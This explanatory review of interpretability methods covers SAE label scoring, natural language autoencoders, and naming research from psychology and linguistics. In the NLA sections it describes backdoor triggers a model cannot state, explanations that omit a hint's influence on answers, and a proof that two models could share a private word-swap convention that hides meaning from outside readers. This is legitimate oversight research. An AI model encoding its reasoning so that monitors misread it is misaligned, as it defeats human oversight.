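The strongest argument for automatic scores is scale, since people could not check a million labels by hand. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs about $200, and that scoring all of those labels by detection would cost less than $6,000. Even with inexact scores, researchers can find the worst labels to revise and compare two explainers or two SAEs under the same conditions. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* made an early comparison of this kind, using simulation scores to compare learned features with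 neurons, random directions and other baselines.

The match with human ratings also supports using the scores for ranking, but it provides little evidence about how well they handle broad labels. The raters judged how well a label fit particular passages, and a broad label such as "Spanish text" fits a Spanish contract well. Small differences between scores also call for caution. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, and found two of them unreliable. The others varied more between runs on the same SAE, and were worse at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones, than researchers had assumed.

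Scoring tests can better detect labels that are too broad if the distractors fit the label or closely resemble the activating passages. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking distractors from features with similar directions in the SAE, and note that many labels in earlier work could not distinguish such features. Researchers can also estimate a label's precision in ordinary text by collecting random passages that fit the label and counting how many activate the feature. In the Spanish example, 10,000 random passages would include about 510 in Spanish, and only about ten would activate the feature.

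To detect labels that are too narrow, a test should include passages from the full range of activation strengths, as Paulo and colleagues' test does. Reporting results separately for activating and non-activating passages also helps, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

Random baselines help test whether a high score reflects anything the model learned. If labels for an SAE trained on a random network score 0.80 and labels for one trained on the real network score 0.82, the 0.82 is weak evidence that the labels describe something learned. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, use a more targeted check for features that seem to represent reasoning. Such features may only respond to words that often accompany reasoning, so they insert these words into other text and use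 a language model to help find counterexamples.

Output features need a test that changes the model's behavior. In intervention scoring, Paulo and colleagues strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much easier the label is to predict from the resulting text than from text written normally. One of their features made the model write words about reputation, but its label had scored only 0.6 on detection. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on intervention scoring.

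Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, switch features off instead. They use the model's weights to work out which output tokens a feature promotes, then check whether those tokens become less or more likely when the feature is off. The effect was larger than for a comparison feature in 88% to 100% of pairs. But they ran this test only on features whose promoted tokens formed a coherent group, about a quarter of all features in two Gemma models.

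A low score can be due to the label or the feature, and no choice of distractors can show which. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) therefore measures how interpretable a feature is without first writing a label, which can help separate the two causes. A matching test like Lucy and Shweder's would also help.

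## Testing a description by rebuilding the activation from it

A scorer tests a label by using it to predict when a feature is active. A more demanding test is to rebuild an activation from its description. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to turn an activation into English text, called an explanation, and a second to turn the text back into an activation. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, the better the explanation has described it.

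An NLA explanation describes a whole activation, to which many features contribute, at one token of one passage, while a feature label describes what one feature represents in any text. For example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a couplet. The explanation of its activation at the end of that line described playful verse, probably about a rabbit. Even a perfect reconstruction from this explanation would not show whether any single feature that contributes to the activation can be described.

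### How the two models learn

The first model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token. It then writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an activation ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Training minimizes

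L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first rescale activations to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so only the direction of the activation matters.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions Anthropic released for open-weight models, it writes several explanations of each activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions.

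A fresh copy of the model hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe, in four or five short points, what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from this style. Nothing else in the objective favors readable text, and the text can become harder to read when training optimizes strongly for reconstruction.

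The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L/V

V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the mean activation, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If V is 0.5 and the reconstruction error L is 0.2, FVE is 0.6, and a typical reconstruction has a cosine of 0.9 with the original, an angle of about 26 degrees. If the activations were more alike, with a V of 0.25, the same error would give an FVE of only 0.2.

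The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount, so equal gains took more and more steps. For Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### What the missing part means

The setup resembles the communication task that Lantz and Stefflre used for colors. The verbalizer is the sender, the reconstructor is the receiver, and FVE takes the place of communication accuracy. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor began as copies of one model, the text is something like a message to oneself. This comparison is an inference, and it has limits. The reconstructor does not choose among alternatives, and the two models are trained together for far longer than any pair of people in a color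 experiment.

As a measure of codability, FVE is closer to a lower bound on how much of the activation a text of the given length could convey to this particular reader. Training roughly doubled FVE without changing the activations or the English language, so much of what was missing after the warm start was due to a lack of skill. The limit on length probably accounts for some of the rest. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the activation cannot be put into words.

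Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose one direction in the activations shows whether the model is about to refuse a request, and it accounts for 1% of the variance. Leaving this out of an explanation lowers its FVE by at most about 0.01, even if it is the only thing a reader wants to know.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give three reasons why useful information may be missing from the text. It may not be in the activation, it may contribute too little to reconstruction for training to reward including it, or the NLA may not have learned to include it yet. None of these reasons implies that the information can't be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise that possibility, noting that a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it, but they call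 the concern speculative.

One experiment found information that is easy to put into words but was missing from the explanations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after reading a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In half of the cases the hint had changed the model's answer, and in the other half it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, was given the activation just before the answer. It ranked a case where the hint had changed the answer above one where it had not 73% of the time on one set of questions and 72% on another. Guessing would give 50% on both. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 87% and 76%.

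Yet none of the 465 explanations of Qwen's activations at that point, and none of the 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. Explanations of Qwen's activations at the end of the hint itself did echo its content, so the verbalizer did not lack the vocabulary. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained to answer one question, while the verbalizer had to produce an explanation without being given a question. Denamganaï also chose the position where the probe did best out of nine, so the probe's accuracy for Qwen is probably slightly inflated.

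Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on another model, Qwen3-8B, using a misleading mark that pointed to a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and the researchers suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The probe results suggest that this is not true of every model and position. Training a probe on the same activations to answer the same question would show whether they contain this information.

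### Evidence that explanations are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether better reconstruction comes with better explanations. They used five tasks in which they could work out in advance what an activation should contain. For all three Claude models they tried, explanations became more useful for these tasks as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification task. FVE was a poor guide for comparing models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks, though this may be due to differences between the models themselves.

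The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behavior would change. In the explanation of the carrot line, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and when the added difference was strong enough, it no longer ended in "rabbit". This is good evidence that "rabbit" in the explanation corresponded to something the model was using, though some of the new verses were garbled.

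Explanations can reveal information that a model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model was more accurate when given explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when given the document itself.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave verbalizers vectors that no text had produced. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Across four open-weight models and about 30,000 analogies, 80% to 87% of the explanations contained the fourth word (here, "queen"), and hardly any contained the subtracted word ("man").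 Even for analogies where the third word's activation alone never led to the fourth word, 77% to 82% of the explanations of the combined vector contained it. A verbalizer that had only learned to summarize typical passages would be unlikely to produce these results.

These results show that explanations carry real information, but not that each sentence is reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often contain false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. General claims about a passage's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For example, when a text is about a historical dynasty, an explanation may include the false claim that the text mentions a particular king. The researchers therefore read explanations for recurring themes and check their conclusions in other ways.

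### Why a false explanation can score well

Naming the wrong king may help the reconstructor, because the name points to the right dynasty. Šekrst and Geld (2026) build a philosophical argument on this kind of case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that says what the activation does. In their example, the first half of an explanation is that a state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half is that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to locate the activation. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police lineup, where a witness's description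 can pick out a suspect without establishing what the suspect did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that truth affects the score. Deleting a single true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the passage also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same results would appear if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic and true claims are the closest on average. Both patterns were noisy, and the test covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

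The edits are harder for Šekrst and Geld to dismiss. In another case, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation also changed the model's behavior, so words about the role of a state can matter. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word moved the reconstruction to a different point in activation space, and that the model's behavior, not the reconstruction score, showed what was at that point. That seems right. The edits support those particular explanations, but they are a separate experiment from the reconstruction test.

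Denamganaï proves a more general result. Suppose the verbalizer writes "recipe" wherever it would have written "contract", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before reading. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ the swap, the new pair produces

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction and every score based on it stay the same, but anyone else who reads about a recipe will think of food. The same holds for any consistent relabeling of the text, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that an outsider will understand the explanation. The proof does not show that real NLAs behave like this, and the warm start and style penalty make such an extreme case unlikely.

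In practice, private conventions seem to be limited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly each time. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations while keeping their meaning. The median rewording moved the reconstruction 2% as far as substituting a different activation's explanation would have, but about one in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would. Denamganaï also gave each NLA's explanations to the other NLA's reconstructor. For Qwen, the other NLA's reconstructor told true descriptions from false ones about as well as the reconstructor trained with the explanations. For Gemma, the reconstructor trained with the explanations did 12 percentage points better, but this advantage reversed when the true description was reworded, for unknown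 reasons.

A bigger problem is that training does little to correct claims that were false from the start. Denamganaï cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which other researchers wrote deliberately implausible explanations for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. Training raised the share of its claims that a language model judged plausible from 0.08% to only 0.7%, and lowered the normal NLA's share from 21% to 7.6%. These small NLAs make far more errors than one would accept in practice, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones. But the comparison shows that two NLAs can reconstruct activations almost equally well even when one's claims are about ten times as likely to be plausible.

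### Telling a true description from a close alternative

Reconstruction also lacks the distractors of a color communication task. The objective compares each reconstruction with a single target and doesn't measure whether the text would fit something else equally well. Suppose the activations for a rental contract and a sales contract have a cosine of 0.95, and from the explanation "a contract" the reconstructor produces the vector halfway between them. Its cosine with each is √((1 + 0.95)/2), or about 0.987. With a V of 0.5, that gives an FVE of about 0.95 for both, even though the explanation doesn't distinguish them.

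Testing a description against random alternatives would not reveal the problem. Denamganaï cites a result from Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a method much like the NLA. Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Picking one candidate from 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, which a rough summary of the topic can easily supply. Chalnev saw the result mostly as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

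To test finer distinctions, Denamganaï used 96 real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model wrote short, true descriptions of each conversation, covering its topic, its genre and what the user and the assistant did. It then changed one or two claims in each description to create up to eight false versions. In one case, a "reality-shifting adventure" became a "time-traveling" one. Several judges, each using different evidence, tried to pick the true description. In an easier version, the alternatives were true descriptions of other conversations.

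The score is the share of alternatives that the true description beats. Because edited sentences can give themselves away, Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from an unrelated conversation and used that score as a floor:

gain = (score − floor)/(1 − floor)

For example, a language model that read Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, so its gain was 0.052/0.437, or about 12%. The table shows the gains for Qwen.

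| Judge and evidence | Other conversations | Altered descriptions | Altered, with the true one reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own reconstructor, comparing the explanation with each description | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

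The explanations were usually enough to identify the conversation but helped little when the alternatives were similar. The reconstructor's small success with altered descriptions came mostly from their wording, since it nearly disappeared when the true description was reworded. For Gemma, a language model reading the explanations did better, with gains of about 25%. It still did far worse than one reading the conversation.

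Judges who read the conversation scored almost perfectly partly because Denamganaï kept only false descriptions that another model could reject by reading the conversation. It is also unclear how much of the failure came from the NLA, because each explanation described one activation near the end of a conversation, and that activation may not have contained every detail. The probe's low gains are consistent with missing details, although a general-purpose probe may have missed details that were present.

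The training objective may not be the main cause either. Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle, a model that learns from examples to answer questions about activations and has no reconstruction objective. A language model reading the oracle's answers about Gemma had a gain of only 19%, but the oracle was given a single general request, "Describe this text", which it was not trained to answer.

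### Rewarding more than reconstruction

Training that improves reconstruction can make explanations worse in some respects, so reconstruction is not a reliable stand-in for explanation quality. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs across four training recipes. Scores on all of their tests improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, explanations kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, but they got worse at indicating when a book was written or how a model might have solved a math problem without writing out the steps. Reconstruction was still improving at that point. Explanations probably got worse because space in the text is limited, and details that help reconstruction push out details that would help a reader.

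Rewarding true claims directly worked better. For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded claims that a language model could verify from the text and penalized claims it found false. Accuracy rose substantially, and the only clear loss was that explanations became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. But when they used this reward throughout training, explanations became vague and heavily hedged. A verbalizer can avoid false claims by saying very little, since "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. The reward therefore has to favor informative claims as well as true ones. Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to distinguish true descriptions from close but false ones, which would penalize both errors and empty statements.

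The same idea could apply to feature labels. The analogy results suggest that a verbalizer can describe directions it never met in training, and a feature of a sparse autoencoder is such a direction, although Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not test any. Researchers could have a reconstructor turn a label z into a vector R(z), and compare it with the feature's direction d and with the directions d′ of its nearest neighbors:

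margin = cos(R(z), d) − highest value of cos(R(z), d′)

A label that can be used to reconstruct the feature but fits a neighbor equally well would have a margin of 0, however high the first term. The reconstructor should not be the one trained with the label's writer, because the two could share a private convention that gives a large margin to a label everyone else would misunderstand.

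## How the annotator's vocabulary shapes the label

People who share a language, a region or a profession also share words that outsiders may not understand. An item's codability therefore depends on which group of speakers is naming it. A feature that programmers find easy to label may be hard for historians, even if both groups see the same examples.

### Colors in English and Zuni

Lenneberg first studied codability within English, but he and Roberts soon compared English with Zuni, the language of a Pueblo community in New Mexico. They tested 24 American students and 12 Zuni speakers, four of whom spoke only Zuni. The researchers first asked Zuni speakers for color words without showing them any colors, so that the choice of chips would not suggest the categories. They then laid a clear sheet over a chart of chips, and participants outlined all the chips that a word covered and marked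 the most typical one.

Most English color categories had a counterpart among the four monolingual Zuni speakers, except that a single Zuni category covered both yellow and orange. The Zuni categories were also spread more evenly across the range of colors. In English, pink, red, orange, brown and yellow together take up about a third of the range, and green, blue and purple cover the rest.

In a memory test, the Americans recognized typical oranges and yellows better than any other colors. None of the monolingual Zuni speakers recognized either color correctly. Lenneberg and Roberts expected this result, but it is weak evidence because all four monolingual speakers were very old, and their age alone could have lowered their scores. Lenneberg and Roberts called the sample unsatisfactory.

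Zuni speakers could describe these colors, but their language had no settled name for an orange chip. The list of color words included one that meant "like the orange", and others compared shades of yellow to a bumblebee or to corn pollen. When ten Zuni speakers named 24 chips, they used 105 different expressions, most of which only one person used.

Stefflre, Vales and Morley (1966) reported the link between communication accuracy and memory in Spanish and Yucatec Maya speakers in *Language and cognition in Yucatan*. Lenneberg and Roberts had warned that the words of two languages may not be directly comparable, and recommended comparing how closely words and behavior are related in each language, as this study did. That relationship can be equally strong in two languages even if different colors are easy to describe in each.

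### Words for smells

English speakers have few words for smells. According to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, children can name only 15% of hazardous smells but correctly identify 79% of them. So a child who can't name a smell probably recognizes it most of the time but lacks the word.

The Jahai, nomadic hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, have a vocabulary for smells about as rich as their vocabulary for colors, according to research by Majid and Burenhult discussed in *The intentionality of smell*. English speakers' difficulty naming smells therefore can't be due to the human nose alone. To be codable, a smell only needs a name that leads a listener to it, even if, as that commentary objects, the person naming it still can't say what it is like to experience it.

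Languages also differ in which senses they describe best. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* cites a comparison that contradicts the old idea that sight is the easiest sense to put into words in every language, followed by hearing, smell, touch and taste.

People describe smells with several kinds of words. *Odor–color associations differ with verbal descriptors for odors*, a study of Thai, Dutch and Maniq speakers, distinguishes abstract smell words such as "stinky" from source-based ones such as "banana". *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, a study of wine and coffee experts, adds evaluative words such as "pleasant". The second study treats a description as codable if it is short, consistent and correct, and uses dedicated vocabulary.

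Many feature labels name the kind of text in which a feature is active, much as source-based smell words name the source of a smell. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) lists 25 randomly chosen labels from an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2b. One refers to video compression standards, another to aviation regulations and pilot credentials, and a third to the keyword "namespace" in computer code. Someone who has never programmed might label the "namespace" feature "computer code", which is correct but fits many other features. The comparison with smells is an inference, but it suggests that researchers should report which subjects their annotators know.

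### One language, two sets of names

People who share a language may still use different names for the same thing. In *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement*, Lefebvre, Turcotte and colleagues (2026) asked 105 French speakers in Quebec and 106 in France to name the same 237 photographs. Average agreement was almost identical, at 83.8% in Quebec and 83.3% in France, but the most common name differed for 33 photographs, about one in seven. For example, speakers in Quebec usually called a sweater a "chandail" and a candle a "chandelle", while speakers in France usually called them a "pull" and a "bougie".

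Not all 33 differences are regional. People in France most often called the tool in one photograph a file, while people in Quebec most often called it a wood chisel, but neither group agreed much on the name. On average, only about 65% of each group used the most common name for the 33 photographs, compared with about 87% for the other photographs. When no name is dominant, a slightly different sample of people can change which name is most common.

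The amount of disagreement about each photograph, measured by H, is better evidence of a real difference between the groups. The rank correlation of H was 0.89 between two separate samples of Quebecers but only 0.65 between Quebec and France, even though the samples in the second comparison were about twice as large and so should have been less noisy.

Anyone who pools annotators from different backgrounds can measure how much of their disagreement lies between the groups. For two groups of equal size, A and B, the calculation is

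D = H(pooled) − ½ × (H(A) + H(B))

Suppose all programmers label a feature "namespace declarations" and all other annotators label it "computer code". H is 0 within each group and 1 for the pooled answers, so D is 1 bit. All of the disagreement is between the groups, which suggests that background matters. If each group were instead split evenly between the two labels, the pooled H would still be 1, but D would be 0 and the disagreement would not suggest that background matters.

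In Shenoy and colleagues' Kannada norms, 80% of participants called an accordion a "harmonium", a keyboard instrument common in Indian music, and only about 17% named it correctly. In Lefebvre and colleagues' French sample, everyone who named the accordion got it right. The Kannada speakers lacked a familiar name for the accordion, so they chose the closest instrument they knew well, and they largely agreed on the wrong name because they shared that experience.

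Kannada has no single-word name for a saxophone, and people often called it a "musical instrument", which is correct but vague. The instruction to answer in Kannada may have encouraged this. Many people also borrowed English words, even when Kannada had its own. For example, 86% said "carrot" and only 10% used the Kannada word "gajjari". The most common name was borrowed for 58% of human-made objects but only 11% of natural ones.

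Feature annotators have much the same options. They can use the nearest familiar concept, a more general one, or a technical term that some readers won't know.

### Why people name things at one level

An annotator who knows all the relevant words must still decide how general the label should be. In *How Shall a Thing Be Called?*, Brown (1958) asked why people usually choose one level of generality when many names are correct. The dime in his pocket was also money, a metal object, a thing and a 1952 dime, but adults naming it for a child would say "dime" or "money".

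A preference for short, common words doesn't always explain which name people choose for a thing. People naming a pineapple for a child say "pineapple", although "fruit" is shorter and more common. Brown found it unsatisfying to say that they choose "pineapple" because it is the usual name, since this doesn't explain why it is usual.

His own answer was that the usual name is at the "level of usual utility". It groups things that a community treats alike and separates those it treats differently. Every dime buys the same amount, and a nickel buys less, so shoppers need the word "dime" but don't need names for individual dimes, though coin collectors would. A dog is "Prince" to his owners, who feed and house him, and just a dog to most other people. Some parents call every coin "money" at first, because a very young child only needs to know not to put coins in the mouth.

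This account is weak because Brown had no measure of utility apart from the names themselves. He also admitted that nobody had counted how often people use each name for a given thing. His theory therefore explains familiar names better than it predicts new ones. It does imply that people should change the name when their purpose changes, and some evidence suggests they do. Lenneberg and Roberts noted that a color someone calls "red" among three colors may become "dusty rose" among many. In Brown and Lindsey's color game, English speakers used more specific names once they knew the names would serve as clues.

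Model features have no everyday use that could determine how specific their names should be. An annotator who is asked only what some examples have in common will probably choose the level of detail that is useful in daily life. If a feature is active on boxers but not on other dogs, for example, the annotator might label it "dogs". As with "legal text", whether this label is precise enough depends on the task, so researchers should tell annotators what the label is for and avoid comparing labels written for different purposes.

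### From fixed lists to free descriptions

Some early methods for labeling vision models gave the annotator no choice of words at all. Network Dissection, introduced in 2017, worked from a fixed list of concepts, each already marked in a set of images. It compared the areas where a neuron was active with the areas marked for each concept, and used the concept with the best match as the label. One measure of the match is

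overlap = area in both / area in either

Suppose a neuron is active on splashes, the list contains "water" but not "splashes", and splashes make up a tenth of the area marked as water. The overlap with "water" is then 0.1. If no other concept has a higher overlap, the label will be "water", and it won't show that the list lacked a more precise word.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) replaced the concept list with free descriptions. The researchers showed people the 15 images that most activated a neuron, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models. The researchers then trained a system called MILAN to write similar descriptions for other neurons. One of its labels was "splashes of water", which had no clear equivalent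 in the list.

People's descriptions were often accurate but too general. For example, they described one neuron as responding to text, although it responded specifically to text on screens. MILAN therefore corrects for how common a description is:

score = log p(d|E) − λ · log p(d)

Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person would give description d for the images E, and p(d) is the probability of that description for any neuron. The weight λ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose "text" has a probability of 0.3 for these images and 0.05 overall, and "text on screens" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. With λ = 1, labels are ranked by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 6 for "text" and 100 for "text on screens", so the more specific label is chosen.

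The full correction made the descriptions ungrammatical because it also penalized common words like "the", so Hernandez and colleagues used λ = 0.2 instead. In the example, "text" would then score higher, at 0.3/0.05^0.2 ≈ 0.55 compared with 0.1/0.001^0.2 ≈ 0.40. The weaker correction still raises the scores of specific labels relative to common ones, but by less.

Hernandez and colleagues compared each method's labels with human descriptions, using a language model to score their similarity. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. A third method, which joined concepts with words such as "and" or "not", scored no more than 0.03. The researchers attribute this partly to its smaller vocabulary and partly to its complicated labels. The comparison favors MILAN because it had learned from human descriptions of the same kind, so its higher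 scores don't prove that its labels were more often true.

MILAN's free descriptions still use a limited vocabulary, learned from the descriptions in its training data. For unfamiliar things, it sometimes used a vague phrase such as "similar color patterns". It also called brass instruments "noodle dishes", an error much like calling an accordion a harmonium.

Some methods for reading language models have a stricter limit: they translate an activation into a ranked list of single tokens, so they cannot show a concept that takes several tokens to write. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should first infer "black hole", but the list shows only "black", which could equally be part of "black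 coffee".

Their method, Concept Lens, uses the top tokens as clues. It prompts the model to complete them into whole phrases, turns each phrase into a vector, and compares that vector with the original activation. The researchers tested it on 2,400 prompts and five models, counting a success whenever the right concept reached the top ten in any of several layers. Success rates ranged from 23% to 62%, depending on the model and the method that supplied the clues. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the rates rose to between 80% and 99%.

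The method was therefore much better at recognizing the right phrase than at finding it, like the children who knew smells they couldn't name. The same may be true of people who label features. If so, a fixed list could still help as a second step. Annotators would first write their own description, then look through terms suggested by specialists and choose one if it fits better.

### People and language models as annotators

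Language models may label features differently from people. Grindrod sets human and model labels side by side for four features active on the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby Dick*. The features come from an SAE that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. The model's labels are shortened here.

| Feature | Human label | Model's label, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | "grow" / "grown" | The word "grow" and its forms, especially when used literally |
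| 3139 | Word endings with "-ing" | Verbs ending in "-ing", especially common ones |
| 3962 | Words predicting me/myself/I ? | First-person pronouns, actions, and adverbs about the passage of time |
| 3663 | Physical/human-body-related verbs | Physical actions and states involving force or effort |

The first two pairs differ mainly in detail. For feature 3962, the person described the words the feature predicts and added a question mark, while the model mostly described the words that activate it. Grindrod thinks the model's label captures more of the feature's behavior. The human label fits feature 3663 better, because the feature's top examples include "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", which involve body parts but not necessarily effort.

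Four features are too few to show a general difference, and Grindrod picked this example because it was unusually clean. The human labels here are shorter than the model's, but those in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study were full of qualifications. A label's length probably depends more on the instructions than on whether a person or a model writes it.

Two model-written labels can differ in the same ways. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label a feature without seeing any examples of it. They added the feature's direction to the model's activations and trained the later layers to write the label. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a website whose labels are based on top-activating examples.

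For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the new label was "forever". For another, the labels were "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and "lively atmosphere". The first feature's activation peaked on the word "forever" in all of its strongest examples, which seems to favor the narrower label, but relying on the strongest examples can make a label too narrow. Testing both labels on sentences with "eternal" or "permanent" would help show which is more accurate.

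Meng and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate how the labels differ. For a more systematic comparison, they had a language model judge whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. With the best version of their system, the labels agreed for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. They acknowledge that this measures consistency with existing labels, not correctness, and that the system may have learned the errors in its training labels. It may also have learned their vocabulary and usual level of generality. Agreement between a new label and an old one is therefore weaker evidence that the label is correct than agreement between two people who have never seen each other's work.

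### What a longer description costs

The linguist Charles Hockett largely accepted that any language can describe anything if its speakers use enough words. As *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* recounts, he thought languages differ less in what their speakers can say than in what is "relatively easy to say". An annotator who doesn't know the word "namespace" could still write "a word that programmers use to group names so that they don't clash", which might suggest that vocabulary hardly matters.

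A thousand common words make a million ordered pairs, far more than enough to give each of the 16,384 features in a typical small SAE its own description. But the words also have to mean something to the reader, and most of those pairs describe nothing in the model.

The model's full label for feature 347 is more than 100 words long. At 250 words a minute, reading 16,384 labels of 100 words each would take about 109 hours, while reading the same number of three-word labels would take a little over three hours.

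A longer label is also harder to apply. Every added qualification can be wrong, and two readers may understand it differently, as Lucy and Shweder's students did with "light" and "dark". Exact matches between annotators become even rarer.

People tend to choose shorter names when they can. Kannada speakers usually named some pictures with an English word even though Kannada has its own. Of the most common names for these pictures, 34% had one syllable, compared with 4% for pictures whose most common name was a Kannada word. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that brevity may be one reason for borrowing. A research team that mentions the same feature every day has a similar reason to adopt a technical term or coin a new word.

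Researchers could vary the word limit on labels to find out why one group of annotators does worse than another. They could ask programmers and non-programmers to label the same features in at most 3, 10 and 30 words, then test how often new readers can use the labels to pick out the right feature from close alternatives. If the programmers do better only at three words, the non-programmers understand the features but lack short names for them. If the programmers still do better at 30 words, the non-programmers have probably missed part of the pattern, and a larger vocabulary alone would not help.

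## Features that are real but have no ready name

Some features may be hard to describe no matter who writes the label or how many words they can use. Before trying to name such a feature, researchers need to know whether it is part of the model or a by-product of the method that found it. They can check this without a label by changing the feature to see if the model's behavior changes as predicted, by looking at what the model's weights connect it to, or by retraining the SAE to see if the feature reappears.

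### Testing a feature without naming it

Most SAE features are active on a tiny share of tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50% of them. These dense features are hard to label because their examples include all kinds of text. Some researchers have added penalties to SAE training to get rid of these features.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense features. They took an SAE for a late layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, removed every direction covered by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training alone produced dense features, they should have come back, but almost none did. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still had dense ones.

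Dense features come from something in the activations, but any given one may not match a unit that the model uses. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some may be noisy mixtures of sparser features.

Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense because an SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. An annotator who sees only one feature in a pair is labeling only half of that quantity's range.

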